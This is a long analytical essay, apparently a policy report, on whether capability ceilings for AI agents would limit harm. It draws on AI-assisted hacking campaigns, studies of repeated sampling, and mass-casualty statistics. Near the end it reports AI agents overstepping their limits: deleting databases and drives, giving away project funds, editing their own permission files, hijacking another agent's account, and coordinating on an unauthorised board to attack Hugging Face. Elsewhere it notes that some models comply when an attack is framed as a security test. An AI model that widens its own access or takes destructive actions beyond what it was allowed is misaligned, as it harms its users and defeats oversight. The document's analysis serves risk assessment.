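His pace shows what the agents added. He started using ARTEX and a coding agent at the end of August 2026 and broke into 60 organisations in the next 44 days. The group had broken into only about 30 in the year before, so its rate was now roughly 17 times as high. Easier targets or longer hours might explain part of the increase. Seoul's police said an attack of this size used to need a whole hacking organisation.

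Faster break-ins did not bring in more money. The group demanded a total of 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 organisations, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*. It also advertised for people to phone the victims' employees and press them to pay, at "30 seconds" a call. Only one company paid, about $226, according to a broadcaster's report cited in Cybernews' *High risk, no reward*. Police had caught the other six members between July and September, as the break-ins were speeding up.

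Professional spies use ARTEX as well. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, a Chinese espionage group called Vapor Panda used it against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and got into at least nine. Microsoft attributed another campaign to Storm-0940, a China-aligned group that attacked a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and tried to reach more than 2,250 of its customers through it.

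The FBI said in its alert that the attack in that campaign "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers, but the security firm Huntress confirmed break-ins at only 162, about 7% of them. The real number of break-ins may lie between the two, since Huntress can see only some of the victims' networks.

None of these cases involves a confirmed novice. The South Korean had three years of professional practice, and the two Chinese groups are professionals. A Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX and Claude Code against three Korean banks and exposed the data of about 67,000 people, but iAfrica doesn't indicate how skilled that person was. The FBI's phrase "minimal technical expertise" is therefore better read as a judgement about what the program makes possible than as a description of its known users. The bureau also has a reason to stress how little skill an attack might take, because it wants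 organisations to repair their systems quickly.

ARTEX still matters for a capability ceiling because its developer had to do the expert work of organising an attack only once, as Mirai's creators did with their program. The FBI found that attackers mostly connected it to DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and rarely refuse when a user describes the attack as a security test. If a model that falls below the ceiling by itself can do expert work inside a harness like ARTEX, regulators who test only the model will miss that ability. The popularity of the Flash models doesn't prove they have it, since attackers may have accepted more failures in exchange for a lower price.

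### Does the operator's skill still matter?

Researchers who have studied many attackers disagree about how much the human's ability matters. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave each account holder a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of ratings for the attacker, the AI's help and the actual or possible damage. The share of account holders at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

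In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), attackers' technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the other ratings. The least skilled attackers used AI for about 16 different hacking techniques on average, and the most skilled for about 20.

These numbers measure what people asked for more than what they achieved. Guru and colleagues say their score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. They also chose accounts for which they had detailed evidence, which probably leaves out people who tried briefly and gave up. If most of those people were beginners, the sample makes beginners look more capable than they are. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the company may also have become better at detecting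 serious misuse, which would explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%.

Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, collected instructions and code that hackers had accidentally left exposed. It concluded that an attacker's skill "largely determines" how much AI helps. Unskilled people could make malicious programs that technically worked but could hardly improve or repair them, while experts built far more effective ones.

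One operator who knew little programming had an AI build a system for flooding websites with traffic, and he seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. Whenever something broke, he had to persuade the AI to help again. Another man understood his bulk email business well but couldn't check the software an AI wrote for him. Every message he sent in the period Talos could see failed a standard authentication test, and Gmail began to restrict his mail.

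A more capable French-speaking operator used AI to turn published research on a known flaw into a program that searched the internet for passwords and keys. Talos rated him as intermediate at running attacks but novice-to-intermediate at programming. His program had poor detection and some features that didn't work. One of his target lists held 9,180 systems, and the files Talos recovered held data from 54. If all 54 came from that list, he succeeded with about one system in 170, far less often than the agents in the Cairn campaign. At a few cents an attempt, that rate could still be profitable.

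Skilled operators, by contrast, built a harness called Hephaestus that ran campaigns without supervision over several months, mostly against victims in Southeast Asia. It split each operation among more than a dozen specialised agents.

Talos's analysts judged skill partly from what each attacker built, a weakness that Anthropic tried to avoid. A clumsy program used to show that its maker lacks skill can't also be independent evidence that unskilled people get clumsy results. For the French-speaking operator, the analysts had no conversations, only his instruction files, his tools and the tools' output. Talos also sees only hackers who left their files exposed, so careful experts are probably missing. Cisco sells security products, and Talos urges companies to use AI agents in their own defence, but that advice would make sense whichever side was right about skill.

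The two findings can be reconciled. Anthropic found that a beginner can now ask an agent for almost everything an expert would ask for, and Talos observed that he gets less out of it, particularly when something goes wrong. The firewall attacker AWS described, for example, had AI plans for every stage of an attack but got stuck as soon as one of them failed. Amazon's head of security nevertheless described AI as "lowering the barrier to entry" for criminals, according to CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*.

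The gap may be closing because agents are taking over the repairs too. OALABS's novice rarely had to fix anything himself. Guru and colleagues argue that the most dangerous attackers now differ from the rest in the harness they build around a model. Their highest-scoring case, a state-sponsored spying campaign, used no more techniques than many medium-risk ones. Building such a harness takes skill, so their finding is better evidence that the useful skill has changed than that skill no longer matters. But people can also download a harness, such as ARTEX, which appeared about a month after they published.

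### Which of the attacks needed an expert

The table sorts the cases by where the hardest technical work came from. The last column is an estimate, because nobody has rerun any of these attacks with a weaker model.

| Case | Operator | Source of the hardest technical work | Likely effect of a capability ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 firewalls | Low to medium skill | Hardly any needed: the passwords were weak | Small |
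| 14 companies | Beginner | The agent | Large |
| South Korean group | Former security tester | The operator, the agent and ARTEX's developer | Slower attacks, since he had already broken into about 30 organisations |
| French-speaking collector of passwords and keys | Intermediate attacker, weak programmer | Published research on a known flaw | Probably small, since the code was already poor |
| Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 | Professional spies | The operators, the agents and ARTEX's developer | Slower attacks |

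The firewall and password collector cases should worry anyone who would permit general autonomous agents below expert level. In both, AI of modest ability helped someone attack thousands of systems or break into hundreds, and the mistakes in its code didn't stop the attacker. In a similar case Talos found, a Turkish-speaking operator got into 814 file-sharing programs, most of them still using the default password, and at the peak had 582 computers generating cryptocurrency for him. He used AI throughout his work, though the recovered conversations don't show that it built the tools for that attack.

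All three operators depended on owners who had left a known weakness open. Their results were wide but shallow, and far below any threshold for catastrophic harm. If the 600 devices in the firewall campaign had belonged to 600 different organisations, and ransomware had then cost each one $1.7 million, the damage would have passed $1 billion. PowerSchool's costs were more than eight times $1.7 million. But the firewall attacker got deep into only some of the networks, and failed against the better-defended systems inside them, where damage would have cost the most.

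The beginner with 14 victims is stronger evidence for a capability ceiling, but his case also shows a practical problem with imposing one. He used commercial agents that were already a generation old. A rule keeping new agents below that level would not remove comparable models that people had already downloaded, just as Li's withdrawal of ARTEX did not remove existing copies of his program.

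## Whether many weak agents can equal one expert

The attackers who did well with mediocre AI had many targets and could tolerate failing on most of them. An operator can also have an agent try the same target again, or run hundreds of copies at once. Whether this can match an expert depends on the task.

### The chance of at least one success

If an agent makes n independent tries and each succeeds with chance p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n, because all n fail with chance (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% for 100 tries and 95% for 300. Reaching 95% takes about 3/p tries, so an agent half as likely to succeed on each try needs about twice as many. By this arithmetic, 300 tries with a 1% chance each match one try by an expert who succeeds 95% of the time.

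*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested whether repeated tries let a weaker model match a stronger one. A freely downloadable DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one try at each. With 250 tries at each, at least one try worked for 56% of the bugs, more than the 43% that the best system at the time fixed with one try. The weaker model could also be cheaper. With five tries per bug, it fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% with one try per bug for $51.

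But by the formula, five tries at 15.9% should have fixed 58% of the bugs. The model needed 250 tries to get that far.

### Tasks that more tries don't solve

The formula overstated the gain because 15.9% was an average over bugs of very different difficulty. Extra tries don't help with easy bugs the model has already fixed, or with bugs it can't fix at all. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula gives an upper limit whenever the chance of success varies between tasks, and that more variation widens the gap between this limit and the actual success rate. If half of all tasks are impossible for a model, its success rate can't exceed 50%, however many times it tries.

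Many tries by a weak model can solve far fewer problems than its success rate on one try would suggest. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, a small Google model called Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems in one try and 7.1% in 10,000 tries. If every try had an independent 0.02% chance of solving each problem, 10,000 tries would be expected to solve 86%. Eight models from another family solved none in 10,000 tries.

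Later papers, including *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), attribute the slow progress to the many problems that a model has only a tiny chance of solving. In Bay and Yearick's version, the share of unsolved problems shrinks as a power of the number of tries. If that power is one half, halving the remaining share takes four times as many tries.

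Bay and Yearick also found that repeated tries at the same problem are very nearly independent. Copies of a model fail together mainly because the problem is too hard for all of them, so how much this hurts an attacker's chances depends on whether he can change targets. The table is for an agent with a 2% chance of success against half of all targets and no chance against the rest, for an average of 1%.

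| Chance of at least one success | 100 tries | 300 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every try at one randomly chosen target | 43% | 50% |
| One try at each of many targets | 63% | 95% |

An attacker who wants to break into a particular hospital may have picked one that his agents can never enter. An attacker who will accept any victim can try other targets instead, which helps if they have different weaknesses. If they all run the same well-defended software, attacking many of them is no better than attacking one.

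*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), a report by the research institute Epoch AI, describes 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 290 difficult mathematics problems. A single run solved 29% of them, and all 32 together solved 46%. Each doubling of the number of runs added about one percentage point less than the previous doubling, and Epoch estimated that the total would stay below 50%. Epoch then gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

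Using other companies' models helped only a little, because they mostly solved the same problems. The exception was ChatGPT Agent, the only one that could search the web, which solved 14 problems that no other system did. An operator whose agents are stuck may therefore gain more from giving them a new tool than from running another thousand copies.

### Chains of steps

Even 132 failures in a row don't prove that a problem is impossible. Epoch gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. It would get all ten right about 0.1% of the time, so it would need roughly 700 tries for an even chance of one success. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) argues more generally that a test with a fixed number of tries per problem can't by itself establish what many more tries would achieve.

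An agent that can check its work needs far fewer tries. If it can tell whether each step has worked and can try each one up to five times, it completes a given step 97% of the time and all ten steps 73% of the time, with at most 50 tries at single steps. An agent that learned only at the end whether it had succeeded, and had to start over after each failure, would need about 1,330 complete runs for the same chance.

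Breaking into a company's network requires a chain of steps. AISI tests models on simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to complete. It has estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours and, more recently, 20. According to AISI, with 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Buying more tokens requires no technical skill, so a novice with money can do it as easily as an expert.

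AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. If the steps were equally hard, a 30% success rate would mean that it completed each one about 96% of the time, counting its own retries. An agent that completed each step 80% of the time would finish the network about once in 1,260 attempts. On a long chain of steps, a modestly less skilled agent can therefore need at least a hundred times as many attempts.

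Agents also struggle with long chains of steps in other tests. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated attacks, reports that the best systems still have trouble with the many steps that follow a break-in and that their results vary greatly from run to run. An attacker therefore has some reason to try again, since a second run may succeed where the first failed.

An attacker can use a fixed number of tokens on one long run or on many short ones. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If each short run has an independent 5% chance of success, 25 of them have a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with 30% for one long run using the same number of tokens. But if the 5% means that the model can finish only one task in 20 within 2 million tokens,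 25 short runs at each task will still solve only that one.

AISI has evidence that tasks do require a minimum number of tokens. Its *More compute, more capability* (2026) compares the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each of 289 hacking and software tasks with the time the task takes a skilled person. The paper reports that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model finished the 32-step network with fewer than 30 million tokens. The relationship between tokens and time is approximate, and AISI cautions that the minimum may change as models improve.

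Working with Irregular, AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens for each of its shorter hacking tasks. The agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after using more than 10 million. The average run cost around $10 and every run cost less than $60, so a criminal could easily afford the larger budget. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, so each gain cost twice as much as the last. The cost per success, counting failed runs, fell at first and then rose as agents kept working on attempts they had already ruined.

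*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, more directly compared the two ways of spending tokens. Running many short attempts side by side helped most with written questions and least with tasks where the agent works in a computer system that changes as it acts. Hacking is the second kind of task, but the researchers left their hacking tests out of this comparison.

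### Recognising the right answer

The formula counts a success whenever any try is right, but someone must also be able to tell which try was right. Suppose 101 copies of a model answer a yes-or-no question and the majority's answer is chosen. If each copy is right 60% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 98% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 2% of the time, and adding more copies lowers that figure.

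When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, but only if it is the most common. If a model gives a particular wrong answer more often than any other answer, adding votes makes that wrong answer more likely to win. Bay and Yearick use the term "identifiability gap" for the problems that a model can solve but whose solutions it can't pick out.

Brown and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-8B try each of a set of mathematics problems 10,000 times, and it produced the right answer at least once for 98% of them. But when the researchers picked one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers, neither method was right on much more than 41% of the problems. That was hardly better than with 100 tries.

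Many attackers can tell whether an attempt has worked. They can see whether a stolen password opens an account or whether a scam victim has paid. AISI found that extra tokens help most where an agent can test its own work, for instance by running code or trying an attack. On a set of medical conversations, which offer no such test, every model stopped improving within the usual token budget.

In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, some agents learned after each submission whether it was right, while others learned only that it had been saved. Repeated submissions helped on every test. Knowing the result made the biggest difference on expert-level exam questions and difficult software repairs.

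Checking answers can also take more work than producing them, as it probably did when people had to separate the real flaws from the false ones in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reports on Chrome extensions. Someone following an agent's instructions for making a weapon might discover a mistake only after weeks of laboratory work, if at all, and some steps can be tried only once.

### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

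Mathematical proofs can be checked almost perfectly, so mathematics is a good place to compare repeated attempts with skill. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized and that nobody had settled by August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language whose software verifies every step of a proof. Each model got one try per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

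A then-unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none in a combined 272 attempts. Some of the failures may have come from having to write the proof in Lean, which can take far longer than finding the argument.

Epoch then gave Astra more tries, often with larger budgets or a different harness, and it settled three more problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that these runs were unsystematic and don't count as a benchmark score. They are still useful because few experiments report so many expensive repeated attempts.

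| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others, tried two to five times each | 0 of 172 | |

Of these 192 attempts, 14 (7%) succeeded, but ten of the 14 were on just two conjectures. Repetition helped with the three conjectures in the middle of the table, which a single try could easily have missed. Astra failed in all 172 tries on the other 56. With an average chance of 2% per try, it would have succeeded at least once about 97% of the time, so its real chance was probably lower.

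Astra's first run over all 68 conjectures cost about $20,000, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Epoch spent 11 times as much for two and a half times as many solutions. An attacker with only a few possible targets would get similarly poor returns.

Conjecture 74 offers the clearest comparison between models. Astra settled it every time, once for only $47, while the other four models each spent $300 on a single try and failed. Those failures are weak evidence that the four can't settle it, because if each had a one-in-six chance, all of them would still fail about half the time. Nobody has yet given the weaker models hundreds of tries.

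A problem that one model can't solve may soon be solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been settled by October 29, many of them by the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. An estimate of what any number of agents can't do therefore applies only to the models and tools it was based on.

### Agents working together

Agents can also divide a task instead of each working alone, but then they use tokens to share their findings and may pass on mistakes.

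*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation. In some teams a coordinator assigned the work, in others the agents talked to one another, and in others they had no contact. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent.

Teams did best on financial analysis. One agent could read regulatory news while another studied company filings and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. This raised the average score from 35% for a single agent to 63%. On planning tasks set in the video game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, which scored 57%. Teams whose agents worked without contact scored 17%.

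To make a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although both pieces of information were available to every agent. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between them used up tokens that the agents needed for planning.

Across all the tasks, teams did no better on average than single agents. They tended to do worse when a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less room to improve. This suggests that weak agents have the most to gain from teamwork, but the pattern doesn't always hold. On a set of command-line tasks, single agents succeeded only 34% of the time, and adding a coordinator reduced that to 28%.

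The study also reports that mistakes increased 17-fold among agents that did not communicate and about fourfold among agents with a coordinator. Those figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3.

Kim and colleagues tested teams of no more than four agents, so their results don't show how hundreds would perform. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have seldom studied the number of agents, coordination overhead and the quality of the work together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board in July 2026 and that roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. These were frontier models, so the incident is poor evidence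 about weak agents.

Coordination overhead matters only when agents share a task. A gang running 10,000 scam conversations doesn't need its agents to talk to one another, and neither does someone trying passwords on thousands of firewalls. An attack on one large, well-defended network is harder to divide, because much of what an agent can usefully do next depends on what the others have just found.

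### What a weaker model would have to spend

Extra computation helps strong models more than weak ones. AISI estimated the longest hacking task that a model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from about 40 minutes to four hours for one recent model, and from about two hours to 14 for the best. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, thinks that for most tasks today, an agent's score levels off sooner than a person's as spending increases.

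More computing at run time can still substitute for some training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimates that developers can train a model with a tenth of the computing if users then use about 25 times as much to run it. The estimate is an average. Larger models gain more from each extra token on long, difficult tasks, and smaller ones gain more on easy tasks. In every period MIRI examined, performance stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens.

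At that rate, an attempt that cost $4 in the Cairn campaign would cost about $100 with a model trained on a tenth of the computing, which is still less than a tenth of the $1,150 assumed for a person's time. With a model trained on a hundredth of the computing, it would cost about $2,500, more than the person's time. These figures assume that the weaker model can do the job at all, which is more likely if the target is a small online shop than if it is a company whose defences take a long series of difficult steps to get past.

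## Mass killings by people without specialist skill

Most of the attackers described so far took money or data. But the California and New York laws also count an event as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and people with no specialist skill have caused such events.

### Five attacks

On February 18, 2003, Kim Dae-han, a 56-year-old former taxi driver, set fire to a subway train in the South Korean city of Daegu. A stroke had left him partly paralysed. The fire spread to a second train that stopped at the same station, and 192 people died. Kim acted alone, had no training, and had the same access as any other passenger.

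The table compares his attack with four others. The death tolls leave out the attackers.

| Attack | Deaths | Perpetrators | Training | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daegu, South Korea, 2003 | 192 | One | None | An ordinary passenger's |
| Nice, France, 2016 | 86 | One, with several others convicted of related crimes | Worked as a delivery driver | A hired lorry and a public street |
| Oklahoma City, United States, 1995 | 168 | Two | Former infantry soldiers | A public street |
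| September 11, United States, 2001 | 2,977 | 19 hijackers, sent by the militant network al-Qaeda | Four had learned to fly | Ordinary passengers' seats |
| Rwanda, 1994 | About 500,000 to 800,000 | Probably hundreds of thousands | Mostly none, though soldiers and militias led | The state's army and local officials |

One or two people carried out each of the first three attacks, and all three passed the threshold in the state laws. Only the last two reached the "thousands" of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and both required organisation. Al-Qaeda chose, paid and directed the hijackers. In Rwanda, the government's army, militias and local officials organised the killing of the Tutsi minority.

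Some scholars estimate that about 200,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide. If so, each killed between two and four people on average, compared with about 157 for each September 11 hijacker. The death toll was high because there were so many killers, who needed hardly any skill, and it accumulated over many massacres in about 100 days.

### How often attacks kill this many

Most attacks kill few people or none. The largest record of them is the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), kept by START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland. According to *Terrorist Attacks against Sports Venues*, it held 201,183 entries for 1970 to 2019.

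The GTD covers only attacks by non-state groups and individuals with political, religious or similar aims, so it omits killings by governments, such as the Rwandan genocide. It also seems to omit Kim's attack in Daegu, since he acted out of a personal grievance. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* lists 779 attacks from the GTD, which killed an average of 1.44 people each. The deadliest killed 184 people, fewer than Kim did.

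Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) used a similar database in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*. Fatal attacks worldwide since 1968 had killed 4.35 people on average, but a few had killed hundreds. They found that the deadlier attacks follow a power law, in which events become rarer at a steady rate as their size grows. City populations follow the same pattern, with many small cities and a few very large ones.

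*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) applied this pattern to 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. About 8% of them killed ten or more people. The paper's curve implies that attacks killing at least 100 people are about 25 times rarer than those killing at least ten. It also implies that a little under 1% of deadly attacks, or somewhat over 100 in four decades, killed more than 50 people.

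The researchers then left out the September 11 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people, and estimated how likely such an attack had been. The next largest, a coordinated truck bombing in Iraq, had killed about 500. On the power-law curve, each deadly attack had about a 1 in 37,000 chance of killing as many people as the New York attack. Over 13,274 attacks, that gives a 30% chance of at least one. Other plausible curves give chances between 11% and 35%.

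The chance of another attack that large therefore depends heavily on the number of attacks. Clauset and Woodard forecast a 4% to 12% chance within ten years if there are 400 deadly attacks a year, 19% to 46% if there are 2,000, and 64% to 94% if there are 10,000.

These forecasts assume that every attack is an independent draw from one distribution. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that other statisticians questioned this assumption, and Clauset and Woodard don't believe it holds strictly. The assumption matters here because a rise in crude attacks alone would probably add much less to the risk than the forecasts suggest. *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades* found that most terrorist attacks with edged weapons had one or two casualties. Ten thousand more of them would kill many people in total but would hardly make another attack on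 the scale of September 11 more likely.

Arson and vehicle attacks also usually kill few people. *Resilience of German clinics in amok and terrorist situations* counts 176 fire attacks on medical buildings worldwide between 1970 and 2017, which killed a total of 24 people. *Factors Associated with the Number of Injured and Fatalities* (Valiño, Castro-Delgado and colleagues, 2024) covers 46 vehicle attacks between 2000 and 2021 that each killed or injured at least five people. These attacks killed 206 people, 86 of them in Nice, and the other 45 attacks killed fewer than three people each on average. Daegu and Nice show how much harm one unskilled person can do, but they are extreme cases.

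### Lone attackers and organised groups

The five cases suggest that a lone attacker can kill tens or hundreds of people, while killing thousands takes an organisation, many participants or a state. Comparisons of lone and group attacks only partly support this.

The political scientist Brian J. Phillips compared attacks in 15 countries between 1970 and 2010 in *Are lone wolves or terrorist groups more deadly* (Good Authority, 2016). The average group attack killed almost one person, and the average lone attack about half as many. In the United States, however, lone attacks were usually deadlier. Phillips thinks this is probably because American surveillance and federal policing make it unusually hard for groups to organise an attack. Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Attacks from lone terrorists in the US are more severe*, also found that lone attackers there did more harm, particularly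 when injuries are counted.

Lone attackers are harder to stop. START found that they take fewer preparatory steps per incident than group members, so police have less to notice. Vision of Humanity, a website that publishes research on conflict, reports that in Europe between 1994 and 2021, lone jihadists launched over 61% of their plots and groups only 18%. If group attacks are twice as deadly, as Phillips's averages suggest, a lone plot would still kill about 1.7 times as many people on average as a group plot. The launch rates and death tolls come from different sets of attacks, so this is only a rough illustration, but it shows how a crude plan can do more harm than a better one that police are more likely to discover.

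Clauset and Gleditsch (2009) challenge the pattern most directly in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*. They found that a group's size and experience made no clear difference to how many people each attack killed. Larger and more experienced groups killed more people in total because they attacked more often. The median gap between a group's attacks fell from 124 days after the first attack to 21 days after the 25th.

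But this comparison can't show what a person acting alone could do, because the smallest category of group had up to 100 members. The test of size also covered only 80 groups, too few to reveal much about very rare events. Al-Qaeda used only 19 hijackers on September 11, but it also needed money, planners and time to train them. Such resources don't guarantee a high death toll. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet it killed fewer than 20 people in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway.

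The line between a lone attacker and a group is also blurred. *Affiliation Instead of Loneness* (2025), from the American research organisation CNA, uses a database of 319 people who carried out domestic terrorist attacks in the United States. It treats acting alone as a matter of degree, depending partly on how much of the attack the attacker planned himself and how much guidance he received from others.

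There is no well-documented case of a lone attacker without special access killing a thousand people in one event, though small groups have killed hundreds.

### When access replaces skill

Some people can do great harm because of their position. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed his airliner, killing the 149 other people on board. He was a trained specialist, but his training mattered mainly because it had earned him a place in the cockpit. A guard with the keys to a building or the driver of a full bus is in a similar position with much less training.

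After the crash, many airlines required two people to be in the cockpit at all times, which limited what one person could do alone. A stricter flying test would not have helped, since nobody doubted that the co-pilot could fly.

Someone with access to a dangerous site might also be able to kill thousands. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Union Carbide, the American company that controlled the plant's owner, blamed sabotage by a disgruntled worker. Its critics blame careless management, including poor maintenance and safety equipment that wasn't working, and don't think anyone intended harm. If the company is right, a single employee caused one of the deadliest industrial disasters in history.

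### What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent has no body, so it can't do what Kim did unless someone connects it to a machine. Thousands of instances can't do what crowds of killers did in Rwanda either. The need for human labour limits agents less. Clauset and Gleditsch argued that terrorist attacks can't be automated, because people have to plan and carry out each one. In 2009 they expected cyberterrorism to need some labour too, though perhaps much less. In the Cairn campaign, one hacker's short instructions set agents to work on more than 1,200 sites, which suggests that simple break-ins now need very little labour.

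Access carries over to AI agents more directly, because companies give them passwords, payment accounts and administrator rights to do their work. An agent with these rights can do damage without knowing how to break in, and without anyone intending harm.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for cases in which AI systems in everyday use acted against their users' wishes or hid what they were doing. They used software to search posts on the social network X and found 698 such incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Most did little harm, or harm that users could undo, but a few were more serious:

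- Claude Code deleted an organisation's entire working infrastructure, including a database with two and a half years of students' submissions.
- Google's coding tool Antigravity, asked to clear a temporary store of files, erased a user's whole drive, including years of photographs and client work.
- An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency project's funds received a request for a small sum and sent the stranger about $270,000 worth of the project's tokens. The token's price fell by 60%.
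- Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon's cloud business used internally, decided to delete and rebuild a computing environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. The full details aren't public.

The researchers say that limited ability may explain these four cases better than any hidden aim. The agents may have misunderstood an instruction, failed to foresee what a command would do, or failed to recognise a manipulative request. A more skilled agent might have avoided them all.

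None of these incidents comes near the legal thresholds. The token transfer, for example, was worth about 1/3,700 of $1 billion. At that price the project's whole supply of tokens was worth about $5 million, so an agent couldn't have lost more than that even by giving them all away. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect the same behaviour to do much more damage as companies give agents control of larger sums and critical infrastructure.

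The study can't show how often agents make such mistakes, because it covers only incidents that people chose to post publicly on one network, and nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. The researchers also instructed the model that scored the posts to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors and rate them lower. That makes sense in a search for deception, but it probably excluded many plain mistakes.

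An agent can end up with more access than a company granted it. In one incident, an agent running Google's Gemini edited a settings file to give itself permission to change files it was only supposed to read. In another, an agent whose access to the chat service Discord had been withdrawn took over a second agent's account and kept posting. An agent therefore must not be able to change the limits on its own access.

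The expected-harm formula also applies to mistakes, but here more skill reduces the harm. Suppose companies run 10,000 agents, each taking 1,000 actions a month that could destroy something valuable, and one such action in a million is a disastrous mistake. These agents would cause about ten disasters a month, while agents that made a tenth as many mistakes would cause about one. A capability ceiling that kept the weaker agents in use would make this kind of harm more common.

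The advantage of better agents could disappear if their owners trusted them with more. If each disaster then did ten times as much damage, total losses would be the same as before, but concentrated in fewer, larger events. A weak agent is safer only if people recognise its weakness and restrict its access. The student database and the erased drive suggest that they don't always do so.

Copies of a model might also all misread an instruction in the same way on the same day if they received the same misleading message or faulty update, whereas ten thousand employees rarely would. If that cost each of 1,000 companies $1 million, the total loss would be $1 billion. Lawyers could more plausibly call this "a single incident" than they could a million separate thefts, even though no agent involved had expert skill and nobody had planned an attack.

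## Steps that more attempts cannot replace

An agent with administrator rights can destroy a company's database with one careless command. An outside attacker must first complete a series of steps, and repeated attempts will get the attacker past only some of them. The others are bottlenecks, for several possible reasons.

| Reason | Example | Why repetition doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Few tries allowed | A bank freezes an account after one suspicious transfer | A failure removes the chance to try again |
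| No feedback | A laboratory procedure goes wrong without any visible sign | The attacker repeats the mistake without noticing it |
| Hands-on knowledge | Growing living cells | Written advice conveys little of how the work should look and feel |
| Physical presence | Turning a valve by hand | Copies of a program have no hands |
| Scarce goods | Enriched uranium | Asking more often doesn't produce any |
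| Trusted people | A money launderer who deals only with known clients | A persistent stranger looks more suspicious |

Whether a step is a bottleneck also depends on the attacker. The valve, for example, stops a foreign hacker but not an employee on the night shift.

### The economics of weak links

Economists have a model for work that fails when any part of it fails. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, described production as many tasks, with a mistake possible in each. The name refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form, the model multiplies the quality of the tasks, each rated from 0 to 1:

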